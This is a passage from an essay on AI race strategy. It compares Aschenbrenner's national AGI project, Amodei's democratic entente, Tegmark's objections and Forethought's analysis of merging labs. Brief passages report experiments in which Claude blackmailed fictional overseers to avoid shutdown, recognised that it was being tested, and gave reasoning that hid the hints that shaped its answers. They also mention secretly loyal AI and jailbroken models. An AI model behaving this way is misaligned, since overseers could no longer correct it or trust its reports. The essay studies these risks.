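Aschenbrenner calls his main claim descriptive. He thinks the government will take control, whichever party is in power and whether or not anyone likes it, much as Congress suddenly spent trillions of dollars when the Covid pandemic became impossible to ignore. He also argues that the government should take control, and calls the project the only sane option. He leaves open when the project will start and how competent it will be. An early start would give the government a couple of years to secure the labs,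 brief officials and build a working merged lab.

Aschenbrenner imagines a project in which the labs might work with the Defense Department as Boeing or Lockheed Martin do, so AI researchers need not become government employees. Labs, cloud companies and the government could form a joint venture, which the labs would join more or less voluntarily, as they made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. Congress would pay trillions for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. Once the most dangerous period had passed, companies could develop civilian products, as Boeing built airliners with technology from its bombers.

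Aschenbrenner doesn't expect the government to be especially competent. The early American atomic effort gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for research, after months of waiting, and his colleague Leo Szilard believed official slowness had delayed the project by at least a year. Aschenbrenner isn't confident that a government AI project would do better, but he thinks leaving superintelligence to startups would be worse. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. He does not say which of them could order a delay or what evidence would justify one, and he admits that almost nobody had worked on how the chain of command should function.

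American allies would join through something like the Quebec Agreement of 1943. In that secret pact, Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to pool their resources to build nuclear weapons, and not to use them against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. Aschenbrenner wants Britain in the coalition for Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for their part in the chip supply chain, and other democracies for their industry. He hopes allies would provide a check on how the United States used superintelligence. But the Quebec Agreement was about using a weapon, so it offers little guidance on whether Britain could insist on a delay that Washington opposed, or block a delay that Washington wanted. Four months later, Amodei made a coalition of democracies the center of his own strategy.

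The coalition would offer other countries, including non-democracies, a deal modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use the technology offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules. China would get its offer after it had clearly lost the race, and the coalition would also promise not to interfere in its affairs. China would therefore be the last to stop, and any earlier delay by the coalition would shorten the coalition's lead.

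The nuclear comparison is weak on this point because making a bomb requires uranium-235 or plutonium-239, which governments can control. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* points out that no such material limits the spread of AI models and algorithms. Aschenbrenner could reply that training and running the largest models still takes enormous data centers, which are hard to hide. That would help a government notice a rival's project, but it would be much less help in stopping a rival that had stolen a finished model.

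### Whether two years would be enough

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, agreed with much of the essay. He too thought superintelligence was probably 5 or 15 years away and that the labs were careless about the risks. But in *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness*, he rejected the essay's premise that researchers could solve alignment in the time available.

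Aschenbrenner's plan needs major breakthroughs within a few years, and some within months or weeks, from a field that had made slow progress until then. A large government bureaucracy would also have to make the right decisions, although many of its members would misunderstand the problem. Bensinger compares this to opening a thirty-digit combination lock. The plan could also fail through bad luck. If superintelligence took far less compute than Aschenbrenner expected, the United States could run its project perfectly and still not have a long enough lead.

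If the problem needs decades of work, the United States would still have to choose between stopping and building something it can't control when its two-year lead ran out. Bensinger therefore wanted the United States to organize an international ban on AI smarter than humans. As a first step, governments could confine frontier development to a few jointly monitored computing clusters, which would let them shut it down later.

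Aschenbrenner's best answer is that AI systems would do most of the research and might fit decades of work into two years. People would still have to know whether they could trust the first of those systems, and later evidence made that look harder. He had hoped to catch misbehavior by reading the models' reasoning. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* reports one set of tests in which the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned only 25 percent of the hints that had influenced its answers. The review concludes that Aschenbrenner diagnosed the problem correctly but was too optimistic about solving it. If so, his project would need a longer lead than he supposed.

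Bensinger also thought a treaty was more realistic than Aschenbrenner did. China seemed to have little interest in AGI in 2024, and he expected its leaders to be driven more by fear of losing a race than by hope of gaining from one. Governments often ban dangerous things and copy each other's bans, which is easier than building a superintelligence safely. Aschenbrenner would reply that China's interest was bound to grow as AI became more capable, and that a treaty would have to survive that change.

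A reader of Bensinger's post suggested that the treaty's prospects depend on what the two governments come to believe, and would be good if both were convinced that nobody could control superintelligence. Aschenbrenner's argument about breaking out applies only to a government that expects to control what it builds. Another reader thought the whole disagreement came down to the probability of catastrophe, which this reader put at 5 percent on Aschenbrenner's view and 90 percent on MIRI's. Depending on every major government to agree to stop looks riskier than building superintelligence if the probability is 5 percent, but less risky if it is 90 percent.

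### Whether the project is inevitable, and whether the essay helps create the race

Other critics accepted Aschenbrenner's forecasts for AI but did not think a government project followed from them. Armies depend on electricity, steel and computers, yet governments mostly buy these from private companies. A bomber's maker can keep its design secret without the military controlling every power station. Nuclear weapons are unusual because governments oversee so much of their production. If an AI model is more like electricity, and becomes a weapon only when the military combines it with secret data and special tools, the government can protect those last steps without taking over the labs.

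Aschenbrenner could reply that the model is the hard part to make. Training one might take a $100 billion cluster, while adding tools to it is cheap, so a foreign government that stole the weights would have most of what it needed. This seems a good reason for strict security, though the government could require that without merging the labs. Whether the labs merge also affects who can spend the lead. If the government remains only a large customer, the labs remain rivals, and each can give up only its own lead.

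Some critics also charged that the essay's forecast of a government project was partly a campaign for one, and would help create the race it described. In their view, if influential people tell officials that national survival depends on reaching superintelligence first, the officials are more likely to start a crash program, and China is more likely to respond with its own.

This is also a reason to doubt that the United States would spend its lead. Officials who have raced for years because they believed second place meant ruin may not slow down when they are ahead. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany's atomic effort had failed, and in the Cold War American officials feared a "missile gap" that did not exist. Aschenbrenner's plan requires a government that knows it is two years ahead and feels safe enough to use some of that time. An intelligence service that is unsure of China's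 position will probably advise against slowing down.

Chinese leaders would also have a reason to attack first if they thought American superintelligence could soon disarm their nuclear forces. Aschenbrenner recognizes this danger and expects countries to have strong incentives to disable a rival's computing clusters before the rival gets too far ahead. The threat of sabotage became a central objection to a national project the following year.

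Aschenbrenner could answer that China did not need his essay, because it would see the enormous data centers, soaring AI revenues and automation of software engineering for itself. He could add that if a project is coming anyway, it is better to prepare for it. But this assumes that the project is inevitable, which is the point in dispute.

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, disputed the predicted date of 2027. If AGI was at least a decade further off, researchers would have time to improve alignment and governments could build trust with each other. He warned that leaders who believed the race would end in three years might justify almost anything, as fear of communism had led the United States into Vietnam. Much of his evidence against short timelines now looks weak. He argued that language models could not reason, but by May 2026 their scores on a test of graduate-level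 science had risen from 60 to 94 percent, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. His warning about exaggerated stakes doesn't depend on that evidence, because a government can overreact to a technology that is improving quickly.

Kannegieter also pointed out that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on the essay's thesis. The fund had grown to $1.5 billion by the time of Fortune's (2025) profile. Critics dismissed him as more hype than insight, while investors credited him with unusual foresight. His financial interest is a reason to check the parts of his argument that would move markets, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

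### What had come of his political predictions by late 2026

Aschenbrenner's forecasts about technology were much more accurate than his forecasts about politics. By May 2026, as *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* records, he had been largely right about the growth of AI capabilities and about electric power becoming the main limit on data centers. But the labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the democracies had not formed a coalition to build AGI. A congressional commission had recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in November 2024, but the recommendation had not led to one.

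The United States had also loosened its export controls. In May 2025, the Trump administration scrapped a rule that would have limited the spread of advanced chips around the world. That December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China if the U.S. government received 25 percent of the revenue. The United States authorized large chip sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as well, although Aschenbrenner had warned against building the most important clusters in dictatorships.

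The review also finds that China kept up mainly by reading published papers and reverse-engineering American models rather than by stealing weights, though undetected theft would be hard to rule out. If the finding is right, even a perfectly secure project would have preserved less of the lead than Aschenbrenner hoped, because others could still have reproduced the labs' work.

Some developments came closer to his predictions. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, and Claude became the first AI model authorized for classified networks. In early 2026, during a dispute over Anthropic's work for the Pentagon, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. In November 2025, Trump had launched the Genesis Mission with explicit comparisons to the Manhattan Project. It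 put the Energy Department's national laboratories to work on AI for science. AI developers later committed $2.4 billion in compute to it, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). The mission did not take control of the developers' most advanced systems.

Aschenbrenner had expected the mood in Washington to darken around 2026 or 2027, and to some extent it did. But some alarmed politicians wanted to stop superintelligence instead of building it under government control. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, did want a government takeover, mainly because he didn't trust wealthy owners with a weapon of mass destruction.

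Commentators were still arguing over the comparison with the atomic bomb. Gibbons (2026) argued in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies were misdirecting AI policy. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* argued that the decisive difference was that the government had started and run the Manhattan Project, while companies were developing AI.

Aschenbrenner predicted a government project by 2028, so it could still happen. As of late 2026, the labs were still separate companies that needed each other's agreement to slow down. They accepted outside evaluators after the White House meeting that September, but they had also asked for an antitrust exemption so that they could cooperate on safety. Townhall called that request dubious and thought the new accord should end it.

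## From October 2024: a lead held by a coalition of democracies

Four months after Aschenbrenner's essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also argued that democracies should get ahead in AI together. His *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is mainly about the good that AI could do, but in a chapter on peace and government he recommends an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies secures a clear lead in AI and bargains from it. He explains in a note that a forthcoming paper of the same name from RAND, an American research organization that works on security policy, lays out roughly the same strategy.

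In 2024, Amodei wanted the coalition to use its lead for bargaining and didn't ask it to slow down. By January 2026, he was also suggesting that democracies use some of their lead to build AI more carefully.

### How the entente would work

Amodei expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty, but he sees no strong reason to expect it to favor democracy. AI could greatly improve propaganda and surveillance, two of an autocrat's main tools. He therefore wants democracies to be ahead when "powerful AI" arrives. By this he means systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and can run in millions of copies.

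The strategy has four parts:

1. The coalition gains a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one". It secures the supply chain for AI, scales up its own systems quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.
2. It uses AI to achieve military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick.
3. It offers the benefits of AI to more and more countries if they support its strategy for promoting democracy. This is the carrot, and Amodei compares it to Atoms for Peace, the American program of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology.
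4. The remaining adversaries become isolated. Eventually they do better by giving up the competition, in return for the same benefits and for not having to fight a stronger enemy.

If this worked, democracies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Amodei calls this hoped-for result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

Amodei doesn't list the coalition's members. He says AI companies would have to work closely with democratic governments, but unlike Aschenbrenner, he doesn't propose merging the companies into one project. He also says that striking the right balance between carrot and stick would take extraordinary wisdom, but doesn't say who would decide on that balance.

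The strategy does not require any member country or company to slow down, and scaling quickly is one of the ways the coalition is supposed to get its lead. Amodei expected powerful AI to help build even better AI, but he thought factors other than intelligence would make this effect smaller than people might imagine. This may be one reason why, unlike Aschenbrenner, he set no time aside for the most dangerous period.

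### Bargaining with a lead and spending it

Bargaining doesn't use up a coalition's lead, but any part of the lead spent on safety is no longer available to bargain with. In a hypothetical case where adversaries would accept the coalition's terms only while it was at least 12 months ahead, a coalition with a 24-month lead could delay its own work by up to 12 months before making its offer. A coalition with a 12-month lead couldn't delay at all.

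Successful bargaining could also give the coalition more time than spending its lead would. If every serious rival stopped competing, the coalition could work on safety for as long as it liked without anyone catching up. Amodei didn't make this argument in 2024. Bargaining would provide this time only if the rivals stopped before the coalition built something dangerous, and if the coalition could check that they had stopped.

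How the coalition gets its lead also matters. Denying chips to a rival lengthens the lead without bringing dangerous AI closer. Scaling quickly also lengthens it, but the coalition reaches dangerous capabilities sooner. A coalition that reaches them a year early and pauses for a year gains no time overall, although its researchers have better models to study during the pause.

### January 2026: a buffer to spend on care

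In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei turned from the benefits of AI to its dangers. By then, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), AI was doing 90 percent of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI. Amodei thought AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation by itself. He warned that the leader might then pull further ahead and become hard to catch, and he wanted to make sure that an authoritarian country didn't reach that point first.

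Amodei also described problems with the models themselves. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who controlled its shutdown button. During some safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized that it was being tested, which makes good results less reassuring because a model may behave well only when it thinks someone is checking. One remedy he proposed was interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations rather than only its outputs. This research takes time, and he acknowledged a "genuine tension" between taking time to build AI safely and staying ahead of authoritarian countries.

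Amodei nevertheless calls stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". The basic method for building it is simple, so if one company stopped, others would get there nearly as fast. If all companies in democratic countries slowed down, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going. He sees no way to persuade them to stop, given how valuable AI is and how hard an agreement would be to enforce.

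He does think "a slight moderation" is possible. Democracies would first slow the autocracies down for a few years by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment. They could then "spend" this buffer on building powerful AI more carefully, as long as they still moved fast enough to beat the autocracies comfortably.

So Amodei now proposed to spend part of a national lead on safety, by slowing down rather than pausing. He didn't say how much of the lead democracies should keep. If staying comfortably ahead required a six-month lead, they could spend 18 months of a 24-month lead but only three months of a nine-month lead.

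The buffer is also temporary. Amodei thinks export controls can provide a few years at most, because China will eventually build its own chips. In January 2026, he considered China several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and expected the critical period for AI to fall within those years. If powerful AI took ten years instead, much of the buffer could be gone before it was most useful. So the usual advice to save a lead for the end works less well when the lead comes from export controls.

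A coalition can also be several years ahead in chipmaking without being that far ahead in AI. In 2026, Chinese models were much closer to the frontier than Chinese chips were.

### May 2026: a target of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published on May 14, 2026, describes two possible versions of that year. Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of China's best, but acknowledged that such estimates are uncertain. It thought the United States and its allies might be able to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they acted quickly. The top of this range matches Aschenbrenner's two years.

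| | Commanding lead | Neck and neck |
|---|---|---|
| American lead in AI capability | 12 to 24 months and growing | A few months |
| China's access to American chips | Smuggling and renting abroad have become much harder | Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent them |
| Use of AI around the world | The global economy runs mainly on American AI | Cheaper Chinese systems spread quickly, especially in poorer countries |
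| Cybersecurity | Democracies use better AI to strengthen their defenses | China's cyber forces gain access to more critical infrastructure |
| Rules for AI | Democracies set them | Authoritarian governments shape them |

To bring about the commanding lead, Anthropic supports policies that would close the gaps in export controls, help American companies stop distillation attacks, and promote American AI abroad. Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

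The controls had large gaps. Federal prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Alibaba and ByteDance were reportedly training their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia, which was possible because American law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to cover remote access, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

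Anthropic argues that tighter controls would work because China is short of chips. It cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Another study estimates that stronger restrictions would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

The top of the 12-to-24-month range would require much more from these policies than the bottom. Suppose the lead was eight months in mid-2026 and American progress stayed steady for two years. Chinese developers would have to progress at about 89 percent of the American pace for the lead to reach 12 months, and at 67 percent for it to reach 24. A 12-month lead seems plausible if the policies work moderately well, but a 24-month lead would require them to cut Chinese progress by a third.

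With such a lead, China would not match an American breakthrough made in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic says this would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules and norms for frontier AI. It doesn't propose that companies pause while governments do this, and it imagines the lead still growing in 2028.

### Whether a longer lead makes companies more careful

Anthropic also argues that a close race would make AI development less safe. If Chinese labs were level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries would feel more pressure to release models without proper safety testing, and governments might avoid regulation for fear of falling behind. On this view, a long lead could improve safety even if nobody deliberately used it for safety work.

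Anthropic's evidence is mostly about how careful Chinese labs are. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had published results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. A US government testing center found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking method, compared with 8 percent for American models. Chinese labs also often release their models' weights, which lets anyone remove the safeguards.

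This is a good reason to worry about Chinese labs taking the lead. But it doesn't show that American labs become more careful as their lead over China grows. To show that, Anthropic would need to compare how American companies behaved when China was further behind with how they behaved when it was closer.

American companies also race each other. In Anthropic's better scenario, a few labs share the frontier, all in the United States. These labs would still be under pressure from one another to skip tests, however far behind China was. None of the paper's three policies would relieve that pressure.

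### Rules for companies inside the coalition

Amodei had recognized this problem in January. He wrote that a common legal framework of industry standards and regulation could manage the race between companies in democracies. He doubted that voluntary good behavior would be enough, because the least careful company can endanger everyone.

The laws Amodei supported at the time wouldn't have slowed AI development much. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require large AI developers to be open about their safety practices, and they exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He wanted to start with transparency because strict rules written too early might waste effort and provoke a backlash. He said stronger evidence of danger would justify stronger rules.

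By June, Amodei thought enough of that evidence had arrived. *Policy on the AI Exponential* points to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that could find software vulnerabilities by itself. He now wanted independent experts to test every model above a certain amount of training compute for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. The government could block or reverse the release of any model that presented an unacceptable risk. Amodei based this proposal on the regulation of aircraft.

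These rules would bind competing companies equally, which a voluntary promise can't do. But while a model waited for approval to be released, its developer could keep using it internally and train a stronger one. The company would lose sales and perhaps some of its reason to hurry, but alignment researchers would gain little extra time before the next model. Amodei added that governments might need more aggressive measures, perhaps relatively soon, if AI came to resemble material for nuclear weapons. In September, he called for the whole industry to pace its progress.

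He described the coalition in more detail in June. Members would share chips freely with each other, withhold them from adversaries, use AI for their common defense and coordinate their safety rules. They would have to reject AI-powered repression. Countries less naturally aligned with democracies could join if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world eventually would.

Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the coalition couldn't order a slowdown. If the United States slowed its companies and another member didn't, the coalition's lead over China would outlast the American lead, but frontier work would move to the other member's companies. This is a small problem as long as nearly all of the coalition's frontier companies are American. That concentration also means Washington would make most of the decisions about spending the lead.

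Some critics don't trust Washington with that power. A writer in the magazine Current Affairs calls Amodei's view of international relations "shockingly simplistic" because it divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies while the American government itself invades and threatens other countries. But in January, Amodei ranked democracies second only to the Chinese Communist Party among those who might use AI to seize power, and he wanted to forbid them to use it for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. Even so, his strategy depends on military superiority, and such limits matter more the longer a government keeps a lead for that purpose.

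### Tegmark's objection that nobody would control the winner

Max Tegmark, of the Future of Life Institute, attacked the entente strategy in the month Amodei published it. Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, argued that it was against America's own security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. If the United States raced China to AGI, he wrote, "the only winners will be machines". His argument has four main steps:

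1. To get its lead, the coalition has to race to build AGI, which could then improve itself until it was far more intelligent than people.
2. Nobody has a convincing plan for aligning or controlling such a system.
3. The winner would therefore lose control of what it had built, and its lead would be worthless.
4. Both countries would do better to develop only AI they can control.

For the second step, Tegmark challenged AI companies to publish their plans. He wouldn't believe a company that claimed to have a secret plan, because sharing it would leave the company much better off if a rival won the race and needed to control its system. He also thought most alignment work taught models not to say harmful things rather than not to want to do harm. He asked for numerical limits on the risk, like those people already expect for aircraft and nuclear reactors.

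One reader replied that such proof is unnecessary because there are many possible approaches to alignment, only a few of them need to work, and several imperfect safeguards may be enough in combination. Amodei similarly considers misalignment a real risk but rejects the idea that theory alone shows it to be inevitable or even probable. Another reader pointed out that someone who expects to build and test AGI safely in a sealed laboratory has a reason to build it first, and that the test results could then help governments decide what treaties they need.

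The third step depends on how likely the winner is to keep control of what it builds. A lead makes the coalition more likely to finish first, but if the coalition has no chance of keeping control, Tegmark is right that the lead is worthless. Otherwise, the coalition has to weigh its chance of finishing first against its chance of keeping control. The numbers below are invented, and the last column is the product of the other two.

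| | Coalition is first | It keeps control | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control is fairly likely, lead unspent | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| Control is fairly likely, lead mostly spent | 85% | 70% | 59.5% |
| Control is very unlikely, lead unspent | 95% | 2% | 1.9% |
| Control is very unlikely, lead mostly spent | 85% | 4% | 3.4% |

Spending the lead improves the result in both cases because it raises the chance of control by a larger proportion than it lowers the chance of being first. But when control is very unlikely, the result is terrible whether or not the coalition spends its lead, and it would do better not to build AGI.

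Tegmark's objection is therefore strongest against the 2024 version of the entente, which was meant to put democracies first but set aside no time for safety. It is weaker against the buffer of 2026, which could also improve the chance of keeping AI under control. If Anthropic is right that a long lead makes companies more careful, even a lead with no time set aside for safety would improve that chance somewhat. But alignment may need decades of research, in which case the buffer would be too short, as would Aschenbrenner's two years.

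People also disagree about which outcome to fear most. One reader suspected that Amodei considers permanent authoritarian rule much more likely than losing control of AI, while many people who worry about AI safety think the opposite. Tegmark answered that even someone with Amodei's fears shouldn't build AGI without a convincing plan to control it, and that China would have the same reason to refrain. He argued that the US and China could keep improving AI they can control, while nuclear deterrence continued to discourage either from trying to conquer the other.

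The fourth step depends on both governments seeing the danger. Tegmark thought Chinese leaders seemed more concerned about extinction from AI than Western ones, but a reader found the evidence for this fairly weak. Amodei expects authoritarian countries to carry on regardless. He also writes that powerful AI was probably inevitable once people invented the transistor. In another post, Tegmark describes a camp of people concerned with AI safety who think superintelligence is inevitable and conclude that their own side should build it.

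Amodei is skeptical of most international cooperation on AI, but he makes one exception that helps Tegmark's case. He thinks countries might agree on limits to prevent biological attacks, because even dictatorships don't want large-scale bioterrorism. Dictators presumably don't want to lose power to a machine either. But governments already know a plague could kill their own people, while many still expect to control the AI they build.

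Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", which he defines as AI that people can control. He would require companies to demonstrate this control before release, as drug makers have to show that their products are safe. A reader objected that this just restates the goal of building AI safely. Another warned that a harmless assistant could still help someone build a dangerous system. Tegmark agreed that sensible standards would have to ban completely unrestricted assistants. Governments would then need to decide how capable an assistant may be and enforce the same limit on companies that could earn a great deal by exceeding it.

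## November 2024 to 2025: the case for and against one national project

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to merge its leading AI companies, partly so that someone could use the national lead to slow down. In November 2024, a congressional commission recommended a national AI project, but for other reasons. Over the following months, researchers looked more closely at whether a single project would lengthen the American lead and make it easier to use for safety. They disagreed mostly about how China would respond and whether anyone could safely hold so much power.

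### What the Commission asked Congress to do

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2024), in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It defined AGI more strictly than OpenAI had, as systems that at least match people in every cognitive domain and surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. This was the top recommendation of 32 in the Commission's annual report, published on November 19, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

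The Commission proposed that Congress fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also proposed that the defense secretary give the AI supply chain a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill the government's orders before anyone else's. A data center for the project would then get chips and transformers first.

The recommendation doesn't mention safety or slowing down. It doesn't mention merging companies either, so they would still be rivals. The Commission's main findings put the United States ahead in AI models and total compute but don't estimate the lead in months. They describe many Chinese efforts to build advanced models, some led by the government, but no crash program for AGI.

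SCSP's *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team* similarly requested "moonshot" programs modeled on the Manhattan Project. SCSP is a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, who had opposed the 2023 pause because he thought it would benefit China.

### No lead until the labs are secure

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) examined what such a project would need in practice. Their company, Gladstone AI, works on the national security risks of AI. They spent 12 months investigating and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators and researchers at the leading labs.

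They conclude that "until we've secured the labs, there is no lead for us to lose." They think Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. In their scenario for how the United States could lose at the last moment, an American lab comes close to superintelligence, and China steals what it needs to reproduce the work, quietly sabotages the lab, and has its own companies finish the work.

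Harris and Harris report that a former special forces operator who toured a $2 billion data center thought an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable it. The center's head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months. Protecting it against that attack would cost only a few hundred thousand dollars. Other weaknesses would take years to fix, because China makes many of the electrical components that data centers need. One Taiwanese company also makes 70 percent of the small chips that monitor servers and keep working when the server is off, which makes it an obvious target for Chinese infiltration. Several teams studying whether existing data centers could be made secure enough had tentatively concluded that they could not, so Harris and Harris wanted to build a new one far from any city.

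Much of this evidence comes from anonymous interviews, often with people whose job is to look for such threats, and Harris and Harris removed many passages before publication. The reported weaknesses of particular buildings are easier to believe than the claim about every lab. More secure buildings would also do little to keep China from using published research, which was one of the main ways it kept up, according to the later review of Aschenbrenner's forecasts.

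Harris and Harris want a long lead partly to give researchers more time to learn how to control a superintelligence. They discussed the danger with 12 current or former researchers at leading labs, whose estimates of the chance of losing control typically ranged from 10 to 80 percent. They would delay China's progress, partly through covert operations, and secure American research before pushing ahead, because faster progress in poorly secured labs might help China as much as the United States. If the project came close to superintelligence before it could control one, they would have it build narrower tools that preserve the American advantage. They also want to keep the option of not building superintelligence at all.

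### Who could stop the project

Harris and Harris propose that the Department of Energy supervise the project and the AI companies do the daily work. Most of the specialists they asked, including some in government, doubted that officials could run such fast-moving research. Private investors would continue to pay for better AI in return for a share of the profits, and the government would pay for security, control and oversight.

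The project would need to be able to halt development for any of three reasons:

- evidence of a serious security breach
- technical evidence that a superintelligence would be too hard to control under current conditions
- signs that oversight of the project was about to fail

Leaders responsible for strategy, security and AI control would each have to approve major training runs. A full-time expert on control would report directly to the head of the project, and researchers could raise concerns without going through their managers.

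This is more detailed than Aschenbrenner's plan, which didn't say who could order a delay. But Harris and Harris don't specify how many people would have to approve a major decision, or what happens if the head of strategy wants to continue and the head of control wants to stop. The investors would have a reason to side with the head of strategy, since a long halt would postpone their profits.

### How a merger could lengthen the lead

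Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives the clearest account of how a merger might help. If American companies pooled their compute, they might advance faster and get further ahead of China, which would give them "more time to pause later". They would also have no domestic rivals, and one organization could decide to pause for all of them. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the paper as a rough note and expressed little confidence in its conclusions.

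The earlier example can show how much each of these matters. Company A is 3 months ahead of company B and 9 months ahead of the best foreign developer. Suppose A merges with two other companies that each have as much compute as it does. In Gan's model, speed rises with the square root of compute, so tripling the compute makes the merged project about 1.73 times as fast as A alone. The table shows the position a year later.

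| What happens during the year | National lead | Longest full stop the leader could choose alone |
|---|---|---|
| No merger | 9 months | 3 months |
| The merger goes smoothly and China's pace doesn't change | 18 months | 18 months |
| The merger costs six months of work | 7 months | 7 months |
| The merger goes smoothly, but China merges its own labs and speeds up as much | 5 months | 5 months |

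In the last row, the capability gap is the same, but China can close it in about five months instead of nine because it is moving faster. The third row shows that a difficult merger could cancel the whole benefit of pooling compute if it lost about five months of work in the first year.

Even in the two bad cases, the merged project could stop for longer than company A could alone. Needing only one decision to stop is therefore a more dependable benefit of merging than the extra speed. But a law that made every domestic company stop would allow a nine-month pause without a merger, longer than in either bad case. So the argument for merging is strongest if the merger goes smoothly, China is slow to respond, and Congress can't pass or enforce such a law.

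The extra months of lead add no time overall, because the project gains them by building faster. In the smooth case, it reaches dangerous capabilities about nine months sooner.

A reader of Forethought's note suggested another advantage of a single project. If each attempt to build AGI carries some risk of disaster, having fewer projects lowers the total risk. With three independent projects and a 10 percent chance of disaster in each, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent, compared with 10 percent for one project. The real difference would be smaller, because companies that use similar methods would tend to succeed or fail together.

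### Why Forethought leaned against merging

Forethought doubted that a merger would go as smoothly as in the second row of the table. A large government project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several competing companies. China might respond by merging its own labs or trying to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips come from.

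A merger could also make the lead harder to spend on safety. A government that had created the project to beat China might find a pause harder to defend politically, even with a longer lead than separate companies would have had. This seems to me the most serious problem for anyone who wants a merger for the sake of safety. The Commission's recommendation is an example, because its stated purpose was to race.

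Rivalry between companies can also help safety. Competitors have a reason to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Forethought believed that regulation could probably limit the harms of competition. If so, a merger would remove less danger than it first appears to.

On security, Forethought expected a single project to be harder to steal from, since it would have fewer systems to protect and more help from the government. But it would also be a more valuable target, so China might attack it earlier and with more effort. The government could instead help several companies protect themselves, or require them to. In the discussion of the note, one participant expected that the US government could give very strong protection to two to five projects.

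Forethought worried most about concentration of power. Competing companies sell advanced AI to the public because their rivals will if they don't. A single project could keep its best systems for itself and the officials close to it. Someone inside it could also train the AI to be secretly loyal to one person, and few outsiders would have the expertise to notice. At worst, a small group could use such systems to take permanent control of the country. Laws could limit the project, but the people running it might ignore them once they were powerful enough.

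Harris and Harris share this fear, warning that a political appointee with a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history. They still prefer a well-supervised American project because they think a superintelligence controlled by the Chinese Communist Party would have no checks on it.

Some protections against concentrated power would reduce the leading developer's lead. Forethought suggested that this developer could be required to sell its competitors models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one. This would stop it from getting too far ahead, but it would also shorten any pause it could take on its own without losing its lead. The country's lead over other countries wouldn't shrink unless the models leaked abroad.

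Forethought concluded that it was very unclear whether merging would be good or bad, but guessed that it would probably be bad because it would concentrate power. Forethought also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent. Someone who put it at 50 percent could accept most of Forethought's reasoning and still favor a merger, provided the project would really use its lead for safety. Forethought said it might change its mind if it turned out that only a single project could be made secure, or that regulation couldn't restrain competing companies.

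Unlike Aschenbrenner, Forethought didn't think a merger was inevitable. Rising costs would reduce the number of developers, but two could survive if revenue from AGI was more than twice the cost of training it. The government could also work closely with companies without merging them. Forethought also suggested requiring companies to get a central body's approval before training much more capable models. That body could then pause such training at every company with one decision, without a merger, but it would have to act faster than Aschenbrenner thought any regulator could.

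### Whether rivals would let the project finish

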